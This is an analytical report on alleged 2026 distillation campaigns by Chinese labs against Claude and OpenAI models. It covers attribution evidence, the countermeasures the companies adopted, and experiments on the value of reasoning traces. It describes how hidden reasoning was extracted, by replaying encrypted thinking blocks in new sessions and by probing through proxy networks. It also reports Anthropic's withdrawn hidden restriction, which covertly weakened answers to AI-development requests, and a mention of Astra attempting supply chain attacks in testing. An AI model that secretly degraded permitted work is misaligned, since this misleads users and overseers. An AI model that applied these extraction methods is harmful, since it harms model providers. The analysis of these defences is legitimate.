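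Claude's API returns a reference in place of the full reasoning trace. Moonshot and DeepSeek both saved the reference, opened a new session and induced Claude to convert it back into the trace. They could therefore collect Claude's replies together with the reasoning that Anthropic was trying to withhold.

The forwarded requests contained sensitive material. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests relayed by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

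The Chinese business publication Caixin put the alleged leak of Chinese users' data in the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The Information later reported that China was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over possible leaks to Anthropic. The investigation suggests that officials considered the allegation plausible, though it does not establish that the leaks occurred. Officials are well placed to test the allegation, because forwarding a customer's request should leave records on the companies' own servers.

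### How Anthropic links accounts to companies

In February, Anthropic said it had matched network addresses, request metadata (data about a request other than its text) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans, and was watching the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

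A link to a named researcher is good evidence that somebody at the company took part, but weaker evidence of the campaign's size, because Anthropic must also work out which of thousands of other accounts served the same operation. Shared proxies make that difficult. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The figure of 151 million exchanges is too high if Anthropic assigned all the traffic on those accounts to Alibaba, and otherwise depends on how accurately it divided that traffic.

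Anthropic again claimed high confidence in September, but it described what the labs did in much more detail than how it had identified them. Shortly before, the NSA, CISA and the FBI had accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies' accusation may be based partly on the same records.

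### The White House accusation about Kimi K3

On 22 July, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused the company of copying Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" in developing K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models that could switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* and Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reported the accusation.

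Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Fifteen days is too short to build a model of K3's size, but Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs in post-training, as with Astra later. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable on 12 June, and Freifeld reported that Anthropic then disabled access worldwide, so customers must already have had access. Moonshot may therefore have had two opportunities to collect outputs, one before 12 June and another in the first half of July, though the schedule was still tight.

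Anthropic's own report is a bigger problem for the accusation. Of the distillation cases Anthropic described in September, only Zhipu's involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos class of models. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic says the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus, and it mentions no campaign against Fable.

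The government may have had information from other sources, such as a cloud provider, and Anthropic presents its cases as examples rather than a complete list. But the published evidence supports the claim that Moonshot trained on Claude Opus around the time of K3 much better than it supports the claim about Fable. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges took place between May and July, before and after K3's release. Anthropic says Moonshot used extracted reasoning to train its models but doesn't name K3, although it does name Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 in Alibaba's case.

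### Replies and objections

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusation. In June, Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters, and it had not answered the state-run Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared there the next day. Xian's post is the most specific reply from inside any of the companies, and it concerns only K3 and Fable.

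The Chinese government has said more. It first responded directly to the K3 accusation on 27 July, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It added that some Chinese models already led the world and that many American companies had distilled from Chinese ones.

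Alibaba had months to query Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a short interval doesn't count against Anthropic's claims about those models, though it is a reasonable argument against copying a model that has just come out. The point that American companies distil Chinese models would support a charge of double standards, but distilling an open Chinese model within its licence doesn't involve fraudulent accounts.

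The ministry repeated its position on 9 September, calling distillation a neutral technique and threatening countermeasures against any American action (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). After Anthropic's report appeared, the Foreign Ministry said it opposed distortion of the facts and smears against China, Now Finance reported.

Outside experts have also complained about the lack of evidence. Shen reported that several AI researchers called the White House's claims about K3 "political" and "reckless", and noted that copyright does not cover a model's output. Anthropic has published more detail than the White House, but not the logs behind its counts, so outsiders cannot check the total of 151 million exchanges or how it divided traffic among the labs. It has good reasons to withhold the raw logs, because they contain customers' data and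 would reveal its detection methods to copiers.

Those reasons don't explain everything Anthropic left out. The same September report lists domain names and a network address that outsiders can use to investigate a network of fake dating apps, but its chapter on distillation includes no such list. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators privately with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, so some outsiders may be able to check parts of its account, but the public can't.

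Anthropic also has an interest in how governments interpret these figures, as it has long supported American export controls on advanced chips. In February, it argued that rapid Chinese progress had made the controls look ineffective, but that much of this progress came from copying American models. It also said that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthened the case for controls. The argument about chips is only partly right, because collecting replies takes very little computing power and the chips matter when a lab trains on those replies.

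Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic was asking the government in June for help against Chinese companies, and that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Large extraction counts strengthen the case for new rules. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to kick away the ladder from Chinese competitors. Tian may also be biased, since Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

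Publishing the counts also has a downside for Anthropic, which sells access to Claude and does not obviously benefit from announcing that rivals copied the model 151 million times or recovered reasoning Anthropic had tried to hide. Inventing or inflating the figures would also be risky, because Anthropic gave its findings to other labs and cloud companies that can compare them with their own traffic. Anthropic's policy interest is a better reason to doubt its broader claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models than to doubt the counts, because the number of exchanges does not measure how much a student model learned.

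## What Anthropic changed after its February accusations

When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February, it was already running systems to detect distillation, sharing technical indicators with other companies and checking some account applicants more strictly. It was still "developing" changes to Claude and its API that would make the model's outputs less useful for training. Most of the later changes reached customers between June and November.

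| In force | Change | What it makes harder | Cost to ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 23 February | Classifiers and behavioural fingerprints | Bulk prompting from coordinated accounts | Mistaken blocks |
| By 23 February | Stricter checks on education, security research and startup accounts | Fraudulent use of special programmes | More proof of eligibility |
| June | Stronger classifiers, launched with Fable 5 | Bulk prompting and attempts to draw out reasoning | Mistaken blocks |
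| By July | Summaries in place of full reasoning | Training on reasoning traces | Less insight into how Claude reached an answer |
| 31 August | Preserved thinking for new API accounts | Recovering hidden reasoning | Errors until developers adapt their software |
| By 10 September | Identity checks on suspicious accounts | Resale, and use from barred countries | Proof of identity |
| 24 September | Charges for some blocked requests | Repeated probing, slightly | Paying for mistaken blocks |
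| By 12 October | Limits on moving reasoning between models, conversations and accounts | Use of transcripts from other accounts | Slower replies after switching accounts |
| By 17 November | Preserved thinking for all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Recovering hidden reasoning | The same software changes, now for established customers |

Anthropic's terms and regional rules both predate the accusations, and the exchanges Anthropic counted in February already broke them, so they do not belong in the table. They cannot explain a later change in the copiers' behaviour, but enforcing them could.

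### Finding and removing the accounts

In February, Anthropic was using behavioural fingerprinting, which means recognising a campaign by how its accounts act together. It was also scanning for prompts meant to draw out step-by-step reasoning. It had tightened checks on education, security research and startup accounts because copiers exploited those most often.

By September, Anthropic had added identity checks. If an account shows signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, Anthropic can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. The checks are aimed at proxy resellers, whose accounts depend on false identities, but legitimate customers whose traffic looks similar can face them too. Anthropic gave no start date for the checks, so they may have begun before or after the summer's extraction.

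Anthropic also began banning accounts faster. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start. At DeepSeek's July pace, a campaign would collect about 72,000 exchanges in two hours.

The effect of a quick ban depends on how soon the copier returns. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the platform's relay networks. The operator was back within days. Its customers also kept reaching Claude through partners offering zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the content of requests. The platform relied on the same gray market in accounts that distillers use, though distillation was not its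 purpose.

### What Fable 5 changed, and what it did not

Anthropic strengthened its classifiers when it launched Fable 5. Customers were using the model by 11 June, before the US government's restrictions and the wider release in July. The launch also set off a dispute that is easy to confuse with the effort to stop distillation.

Fable's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, disclosed a hidden restriction on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building advanced language models. If Fable detected such a request, Anthropic could make the answer less effective without telling the user. It could alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small set of modified weights. The passage Willison quotes distinguishes this restriction from the interventions against distillation, which users could see. Anthropic expected the hidden restriction to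 affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

After developers objected, Anthropic told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, according to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In its account of the episode, OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* lists distillation among Fable's restricted areas, so readers could think the hidden measure was the one against distillation. It also notes that greater openness might mean more refusals.

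The development safeguard affects Chinese labs mainly when their engineers ask Claude to help build a training system, as Alibaba's and Zhipu's did. It does little to stop labs from collecting answers to ordinary programming tasks in bulk. Labs could also still copy from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and Zhipu was extracting reasoning from it that same month.

Anthropic's most restrictive measure is to withhold a model from general sale. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. This restriction also keeps the models from nearly all of Anthropic's paying customers.

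### Hiding the reasoning, then tying it down

The changes Anthropic promised in February mostly concern Claude's reasoning, which Claude now summarises before replying. The summaries were in place by July, since Anthropic says that DeepSeek recovered traces that month that customers would otherwise have seen only in summary. Ordinary developers can no longer see the detailed reasoning that can help them find out why an answer went wrong. They still pay for it, because Anthropic bills reasoning as output even when it doesn't return the text. At $40 per million tokens, 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning add 20 cents to a reply.

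Summaries alone were not enough, because DeepSeek and Moonshot could still recover the full trace. Anthropic's answer was preserved thinking, introduced with Fable 5.1.

Each new request to Claude includes the whole conversation: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of any tools, the earlier messages, and an encrypted "thinking block" that represents Claude's earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed, in which case Claude continues without its earlier reasoning.

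This should obstruct the method that DeepSeek and Moonshot used, because a block carried into a new session no longer follows the original conversation. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among them. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to everyone.

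The starting point made some sense because a network has to replace banned accounts with new ones, so each ban after August brought more of its traffic under the rule. Fraudulent accounts that had survived since the summer remained outside the rule until Fable 5.2.

Anthropic also ties reasoning to the account that produced it. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only that account, or one linked to it, can use a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page for developers, the API can also leave out reasoning from another account that is no longer in good standing, both on these models and on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Both measures make resold or salvaged transcripts less valuable, since a buyer cannot simply feed the encrypted parts back to Claude from a new account. Buyers can still read the visible answers and use them as training text.

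Preserved thinking also covers Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. This helps where Anthropic sees little of the traffic, because an automatic check can block an altered request without an investigator reading the conversation or identifying the sender.

The change mostly affects people who build agents. Their software often shortens old parts of a long conversation, inserts reminders or changes the available tools midway, and any of these can trigger an error. Anthropic has released its own tools for these tasks, some still in testing. According to Anthropic's *Context editing* page, edits made on its servers do not invalidate the reasoning on the covered models. Developers can instead drop the reasoning blocks, but this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. People who use Claude through Anthropic's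 own apps don't need to change anything, though replies are slower if they switch accounts in the middle of a Claude Code session. Leaving conversations unchanged also has a modest benefit, because the API can reuse stored work, which lowers costs and speeds up replies.

Other reported defences are mostly unconfirmed. locoremind's *Security Deep Dive*, a third-party analysis of Claude Code, describes a setting to have Anthropic's servers add fictitious tools to requests, so that a model trained on the records would learn tools that don't exist. Neither the February post nor the September report mentions such decoys. The analysis also describes Claude Code hiding the details of its tool use and summarising the reasoning between steps. Anthropic has confirmed only that it summarises reasoning.

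### Mistaken blocks and who pays for them

A two-stage classifier now screens for attempts to retrieve protected reasoning. Radar Digital lists Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models the classifier protects. The list, which may be incomplete, omits Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, the main targets up to July.

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system wrongly flags, below 0.1%. That sounds negligible, but most customers are not copiers. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are extraction and the system catches 95% of them:

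correct blocks: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

mistaken blocks: 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

At the top of Anthropic's stated range, about half of all blocked requests would then be innocent. If extraction made up 10,000 of the million requests, fewer than a tenth of those blocked would be innocent. The 95% and the shares of traffic are assumptions, because Anthropic's September report does not give either figure.

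A mistaken block can also cost the customer money. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, including distillation cases in categories where it measures a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If it charges for the input at Fable 5.2's list price, a blocked request containing a 100,000-token conversation would cost 80 cents.

The charge is unlikely to discourage a determined lab. Anthropic describes one lab that tested more than 12,000 requests to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At 200 tokens each and the same list price, sending all 12,000 would cost about $19. Preventing such free testing is much more effective than charging for it, and 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that the new safeguards make repeated probing through proxy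 networks harder. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits as well as bans.

### The 90% to 99% reduction

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first figure for extraction after these changes. It reported that "early evidence" suggested new methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more precise version: the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is equivalent to a cut of 90% to 99%.

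The figure therefore concerns only Claude's reasoning, and a lab could lose nearly all its access to that reasoning while collecting as many ordinary answers, such as finished programs, as before. Neither 杨 nor Radar Digital reports the number of tokens behind the percentage or a breakdown by lab, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare it with the July totals for DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The published percentage is also Anthropic's own estimate, and it doesn't show why recorded extraction fell. Anthropic's defences may have reduced it, but copiers may also have hidden their activity better without extracting less, or some may have left for Astra because they preferred it.

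Radar Digital reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the full set of protections, and that it didn't know how long the results would last. 杨 reports that Anthropic also described the system as roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. That comparison is hard to rely on, because a defence that strong would need to withstand the kind of attempt Anthropic had not yet faced.

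Even if the announced reduction was large, it might not have forced DeepSeek to abandon Claude. At its July pace, DeepSeek would have made 38 million exchanges in the 44 days between Astra's release and that of V4.1-Flash 1017. If the reduction applied equally to all of them, and each was as long as Lambert estimated for the February exchanges, a 90% cut would have left 34 billion to 95 billion tokens. A 99% cut would have left 3.4 billion to 9.5 billion, a range that includes the estimated 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set. The usable amount was probably lower, because many exchanges repeat one another.

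### Do the dates fit a move to Astra?

Anthropic's earlier defences do not explain the reported shift well. Detection, stricter account checks, stronger classifiers and summaries were all in place by July, when DeepSeek was still using Claude heavily, though these measures may have reduced extraction.

Preserved thinking fits much better because it took effect for new accounts on 31 August, after the last published counts and 47 days before DeepSeek launched its October update. It also addressed a technique that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had used. If Anthropic's defences did push the two companies towards OpenAI, this change and the related limits on moving reasoning are the most likely cause.

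OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, three days later, so the dates cannot establish why a lab turned to it that month. The lab could have been avoiding Anthropic's new check, trying the strongest new model, or both. The evidence is weaker still for Moonshot, because the campaign that OpenAI linked to it began before preserved thinking existed.

Anthropic's October post dates the improvement only to "recent months". A fall in early September would have come in time to affect the choice of teacher for both October models, but one in early October would have come too late for most of the work on them.

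The November reports are easier to match to Anthropic's changes. Anthropic extended preserved thinking to every API account on its newest models when it released Fable 5.2, which was on sale by 17 November. Nine days later, Reuters' source said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work. By then Moonshot had faced the new-account rule for almost three months, long enough for its older accounts to run out and for the lost reasoning to delay training.

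## OpenAI's records of extraction from its models, and its response

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo complaining about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, which studies American competition with that country. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American labs. The memo came eleven days before Anthropic published its February accusations and more than six months before OpenAI released Astra.

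In the memo, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security quotes the memo as saying that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", which suggests organised collection rather than casual testing. OpenAI also said that other Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would help them build competitors. It accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but said it does not let anyone use its models' outputs to build imitations of its frontier models.

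None of this coverage gives the number of requests DeepSeek made. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released information about distillation by Chinese companies, and called Anthropic's report the most detailed. Without a count from OpenAI, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether DeepSeek took more from Claude or from OpenAI's models last winter.

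OpenAI also told Congress that the copiers' methods had become more sophisticated as it added safeguards. A lab can therefore get around new obstacles and keep the same teacher model, as DeepSeek seems to have done with OpenAI's. On the same day as the memo, Google warned that companies and researchers around the world were prompting Gemini thousands of times to clone it, but did not name them, according to The Deep View. By mid-February, copiers were therefore already targeting the models of all three companies that feature in the autumn's reports.

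### The July campaign

OpenAI published its first detailed numbers on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation first seen in the first week of July. The operators got OpenAI's models to reveal protected reasoning, which is OpenAI's name for the reasoning trace it withholds from customers. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

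*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and grew through the month. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted the extraction pattern, from about 4,000 users. By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day.

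The figures for 24 and 25 July work out at four requests per user over two days. On Alibaba's busiest day with Claude, each account sent about 860. The operators may have spread their requests thinly to avoid notice, or OpenAI may have banned many accounts before they could send more. Either way, extraction at that rate uses up a great many accounts:

1,000,000 requests ÷ 4 per account = 250,000 accounts

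At the average in Anthropic's February figures, about 670 exchanges per account, a million exchanges would take only 1,500 accounts.

The campaign also looks small compared with the traffic that Anthropic recorded. At the rate of 24 and 25 July, the operators would have sent 224,000 matching requests over all 28 days, fewer than Moonshot sent to Claude on an average day between May and July. The traffic built up gradually, so the true number was probably lower unless the last three days were much busier. If the 16,000 requests were as long as Lambert estimated for the exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation, they would contain 144 million to 400 million tokens, or 2% to 6% of the estimated fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1.

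OpenAI's figure of 16,000 covers only requests that fitted the pattern of trying to obtain hidden reasoning, while Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to a campaign, most of which may have asked for ordinary answers. People linked to Moonshot could have collected millions of finished programs from OpenAI's models in July without adding to OpenAI's figure.

### The link to Moonshot

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. News outlets worded the accusation differently. Johnson described individuals working on behalf of the company, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) uses "associates", and Ruberry reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot itself. An associate could be an engineer following instructions, or a contractor or data vendor whose other customers also wanted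 the material. Moonshot's responsibility would differ in each case, even if the reasoning ended up in the same training set.

OpenAI left open whether all of the activity was connected. The 15,000 suspicious users may have belonged to several operations that had found the same weakness, and Johnson gives no figure for the core cluster. The evidence therefore doesn't support attributing all 16,000 requests to Moonshot.

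Johnson, of the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, points out that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. OpenAI told the site that it was sharing nothing further "for security reasons". That is a fair reason to withhold account details or network addresses, which would show the operators how OpenAI had found them, but a weaker reason to withhold the kinds of evidence it had. Anthropic had named its kinds of evidence in February, and OpenAI could have done the same without revealing much.

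Anthropic's September report makes the attribution more plausible. Anthropic described Moonshot recovering Claude's hidden reasoning during the same summer, and OpenAI says that other companies' models had the same weakness. A group that had learned to exploit it on one model would have had good reason to try it on another. But the labs share information about distillation, so OpenAI may have reached its conclusion partly with Anthropic's help, and the two accusations may not be fully independent.

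CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article includes no reply. China's commerce ministry had issued a general denial on 9 September, three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

The surge of 24 and 25 July came more than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so reasoning collected then could not have gone into that release. It could have gone into K3.1 Pro in October. If the people OpenAI identified were supplying Moonshot, some of the OpenAI material in K3.1 Pro may have come from models older than Astra.

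The surge also came two days after the White House publicly accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable. If OpenAI's attribution is right, the accusation did not slow the operators down.

### Account bans

In response to the July campaign, OpenAI banned the accounts involved, tightened its signup and infrastructure controls, and expanded its network monitoring. It also told other companies about the incident through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

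OpenAI took longer to repair the weakness. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, and 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, dates the repair to September. OpenAI therefore closed the route at least a month after removing the operators it knew had used it. Astra went on sale on 3 September, so its first customers may have been able to use the same route, depending on the day of the repair.

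OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, distinguishes protecting individual requests from acting against coordinated campaigns. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and that the rate rose markedly over the summer. When OpenAI finds a coordinated group, it removes the whole network of connected accounts rather than only those it has caught extracting data.

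新智元 presents all this as a declaration of war and expects another wave of bans. OpenAI's stated aim is more modest. It wants to leave copiers with less data, obtained more slowly and at a higher cost. Banning whole networks suits that aim. If a reseller runs 5,000 accounts and OpenAI removes the 50 that look most suspicious, the reseller can move the work to the other 4,950 the same afternoon. If OpenAI removes all 5,000 at once, the reseller needs new identities, payment cards and network addresses before it can resume at the same scale.

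The weekly figure is high compared with the campaigns either company has described. At 10,000 bans a week, OpenAI would have removed about 200,000 accounts from the start of July to 20 November. Anthropic's February accusation involved about 24,000 accounts in total.

The number of bans is still a poor measure of extraction. A copier that uses one account at a time and replaces it five times can add six bans to the total. A rising ban rate may reflect more copying, better detection, or resellers replacing lost accounts faster. Many of the banned accounts probably also served resellers' ordinary customers. 新智元 does not break down the bans by company or estimate how many accounts OpenAI banned by mistake.

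### New rules in the API

OpenAI also trained its models to recognise and refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, using records of attacks by its own testers and outside researchers. Classifiers then check what a model produces for this reasoning, including the instructions it sends to outside tools, because reasoning can appear there even when the final answer contains none.

With GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI also tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. O'Shei (2026) explains in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that if a developer or an agent changes an earlier message, the API drops all the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

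The rule closely resembles Anthropic's preserved thinking, but when reasoning is lost, Claude's API normally returns an error, while OpenAI's lets the program continue without it. OpenAI's approach is more convenient for a developer whose software trims long conversations, but the agent may then repeat work or contradict an earlier decision, and the developer may not realise why.

OpenAI also introduced its rule later than Anthropic did, with GPT-6.2 in November. 新智元 reported on 21 November that OpenAI was still adding the new protections to the original Astra. Any use that DeepSeek and Moonshot made of Astra for their October updates therefore came before these defences. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

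Astra's reasoning was therefore fairly exposed in September and October, while Anthropic was making Claude's harder to reach. This gave copiers who wanted reasoning a practical motive to favour Astra. The motive was much weaker for those who wanted only finished answers, since neither company's rules for reasoning stop a customer from saving the visible reply.

### What customers lose

O'Shei, who builds AI systems, objects that these measures also make agents harder for paying customers to check. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did during a long task and why. The reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, though O'Shei accepts that it isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its decision. If customers see less of it, a faulty process can run longer before anyone notices.

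Suppose a company asks an agent to clear old records from a database. The agent tries to confirm that a backup exists, gets no response, and writes in its reasoning that it will assume the backup is there. It then deletes the records. An engineer reading the full trace could stop the agent between the assumption and the deletion. A summary might mention only that the agent checked the backup and then removed old records, and the action log would list the same two steps, so neither would look unusual.

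OpenAI was already showing customers summaries instead of full traces, so the November rules are not the main cause of this problem. Customers who followed them lost little that had previously been visible. The check on instructions to tools may have a more direct effect. Some developers have an agent log its reason for each action, and a classifier could mistake these notes for leaked reasoning. OpenAI says it trained its models to tell ordinary requests from attempts at extraction, but neither 新智元 nor O’Shei reports how often the classifiers get this wrong.

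Customers can also supervise an agent by requiring approval before it deletes anything, limiting the systems it can reach, or testing its work on a copy of the data. These precautions would have prevented the deletion in the example even if nobody had read the trace. They work less well against unforeseen mistakes, where a readable trace helps most.

OpenAI says it withholds exact traces because they pass on dangerous skills. In an experiment it reports, student models trained on full traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries. That is a reason to keep traces from unknown buyers, but a weaker reason to keep them from an established company that wants to audit its own agents. OpenAI could give such customers access under contract and watch for misuse, although each customer with access would add to the risk of leaks. O’Shei does not propose this, but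 argues more broadly that hiding reasoning should not become the default at the leading labs.

### Is there a record of extraction from Astra?

None of the extraction in OpenAI's published figures can be tied to Astra. OpenAI announced Astra on 1 August, according to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold*, and began selling it in September. It had shut down the July campaign four days before the announcement, so the operators must have been extracting from earlier models. The weekly bans cover the months after Astra's release, but 新智元 reports no breakdown by model.

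The other findings about Astra in the November report come from OpenAI's own work. OpenAI ran the attacks that had a 54.0% success rate and supplied the traces for the experiment with student models. These findings make it more credible that a copier could have obtained Astra's reasoning and gained from it, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot did so. The detailed accounts by 新智元 and O'Shei mention no confirmed case of any company extracting from Astra, so the claim about Astra still depends on The Information's unnamed sources.

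OpenAI's silence about Astra is only weak evidence against the claim. It told the public about the July campaign 64 days after disrupting it. If it had disrupted a campaign against Astra on 17 October, the day DeepSeek launched its update, the same delay would put the announcement on 20 December. OpenAI may also be unable to count extraction that runs through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. 新智元 reports that OpenAI says it will soon publish more details of the operations it has disrupted.

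The records are fairly strong evidence that Chinese labs were using several American models at once. OpenAI and Anthropic each accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in February. In July, people whom OpenAI links to Moonshot were extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models while Moonshot, by Anthropic's account, was still drawing heavily on Claude. A lab with access to both companies' models can send more of its requests to whichever is better or easier to copy at the time, without abandoning the other.

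## Experiments and outside tests on what copied outputs are worth

A copier benefits from switching to a new teacher model only if the new teacher's outputs improve the copier's model. To matter, a defence must withhold something that the student model could not easily learn another way. Researchers can test both conditions by training identical small models on different material and comparing their scores.

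### Full reasoning against summaries

OpenAI's November experiment is the closest to the autumn's allegations because its teacher was an Astra-class model. 日本時事新聞 reports that the teacher worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the reasoning summaries and final answers that customers see and the other on the full reasoning traces. It gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and other software, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test.

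| Stage | Test | Summaries and answers | Full traces | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| Before reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

These scores come from the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. Full traces helped on both tests, but the student with summaries still reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning mattered more than the choice of material. It raised the student with summaries from almost nothing to more than twice the score full traces had achieved without it.

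With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, with summaries at 18.0% and full traces at 13.6%. A student that has learned from long traces may write at length and run out of tokens before it finishes. If so, full traces have the largest advantage for buyers who can use a lot of computation per task.

OpenAI used one student and one training recipe, and says it will test others. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor 新智元 gives a score for a student that had the same reinforcement learning but no material from Astra, so the results show how much full traces add to summaries, but not the total value of Astra's outputs. The student also fell far short of Astra itself. Gooding (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, though perhaps under different conditions.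 OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it cites the experiment as a reason to hide traces.

### Why reinforcement learning can make up for missing reasoning

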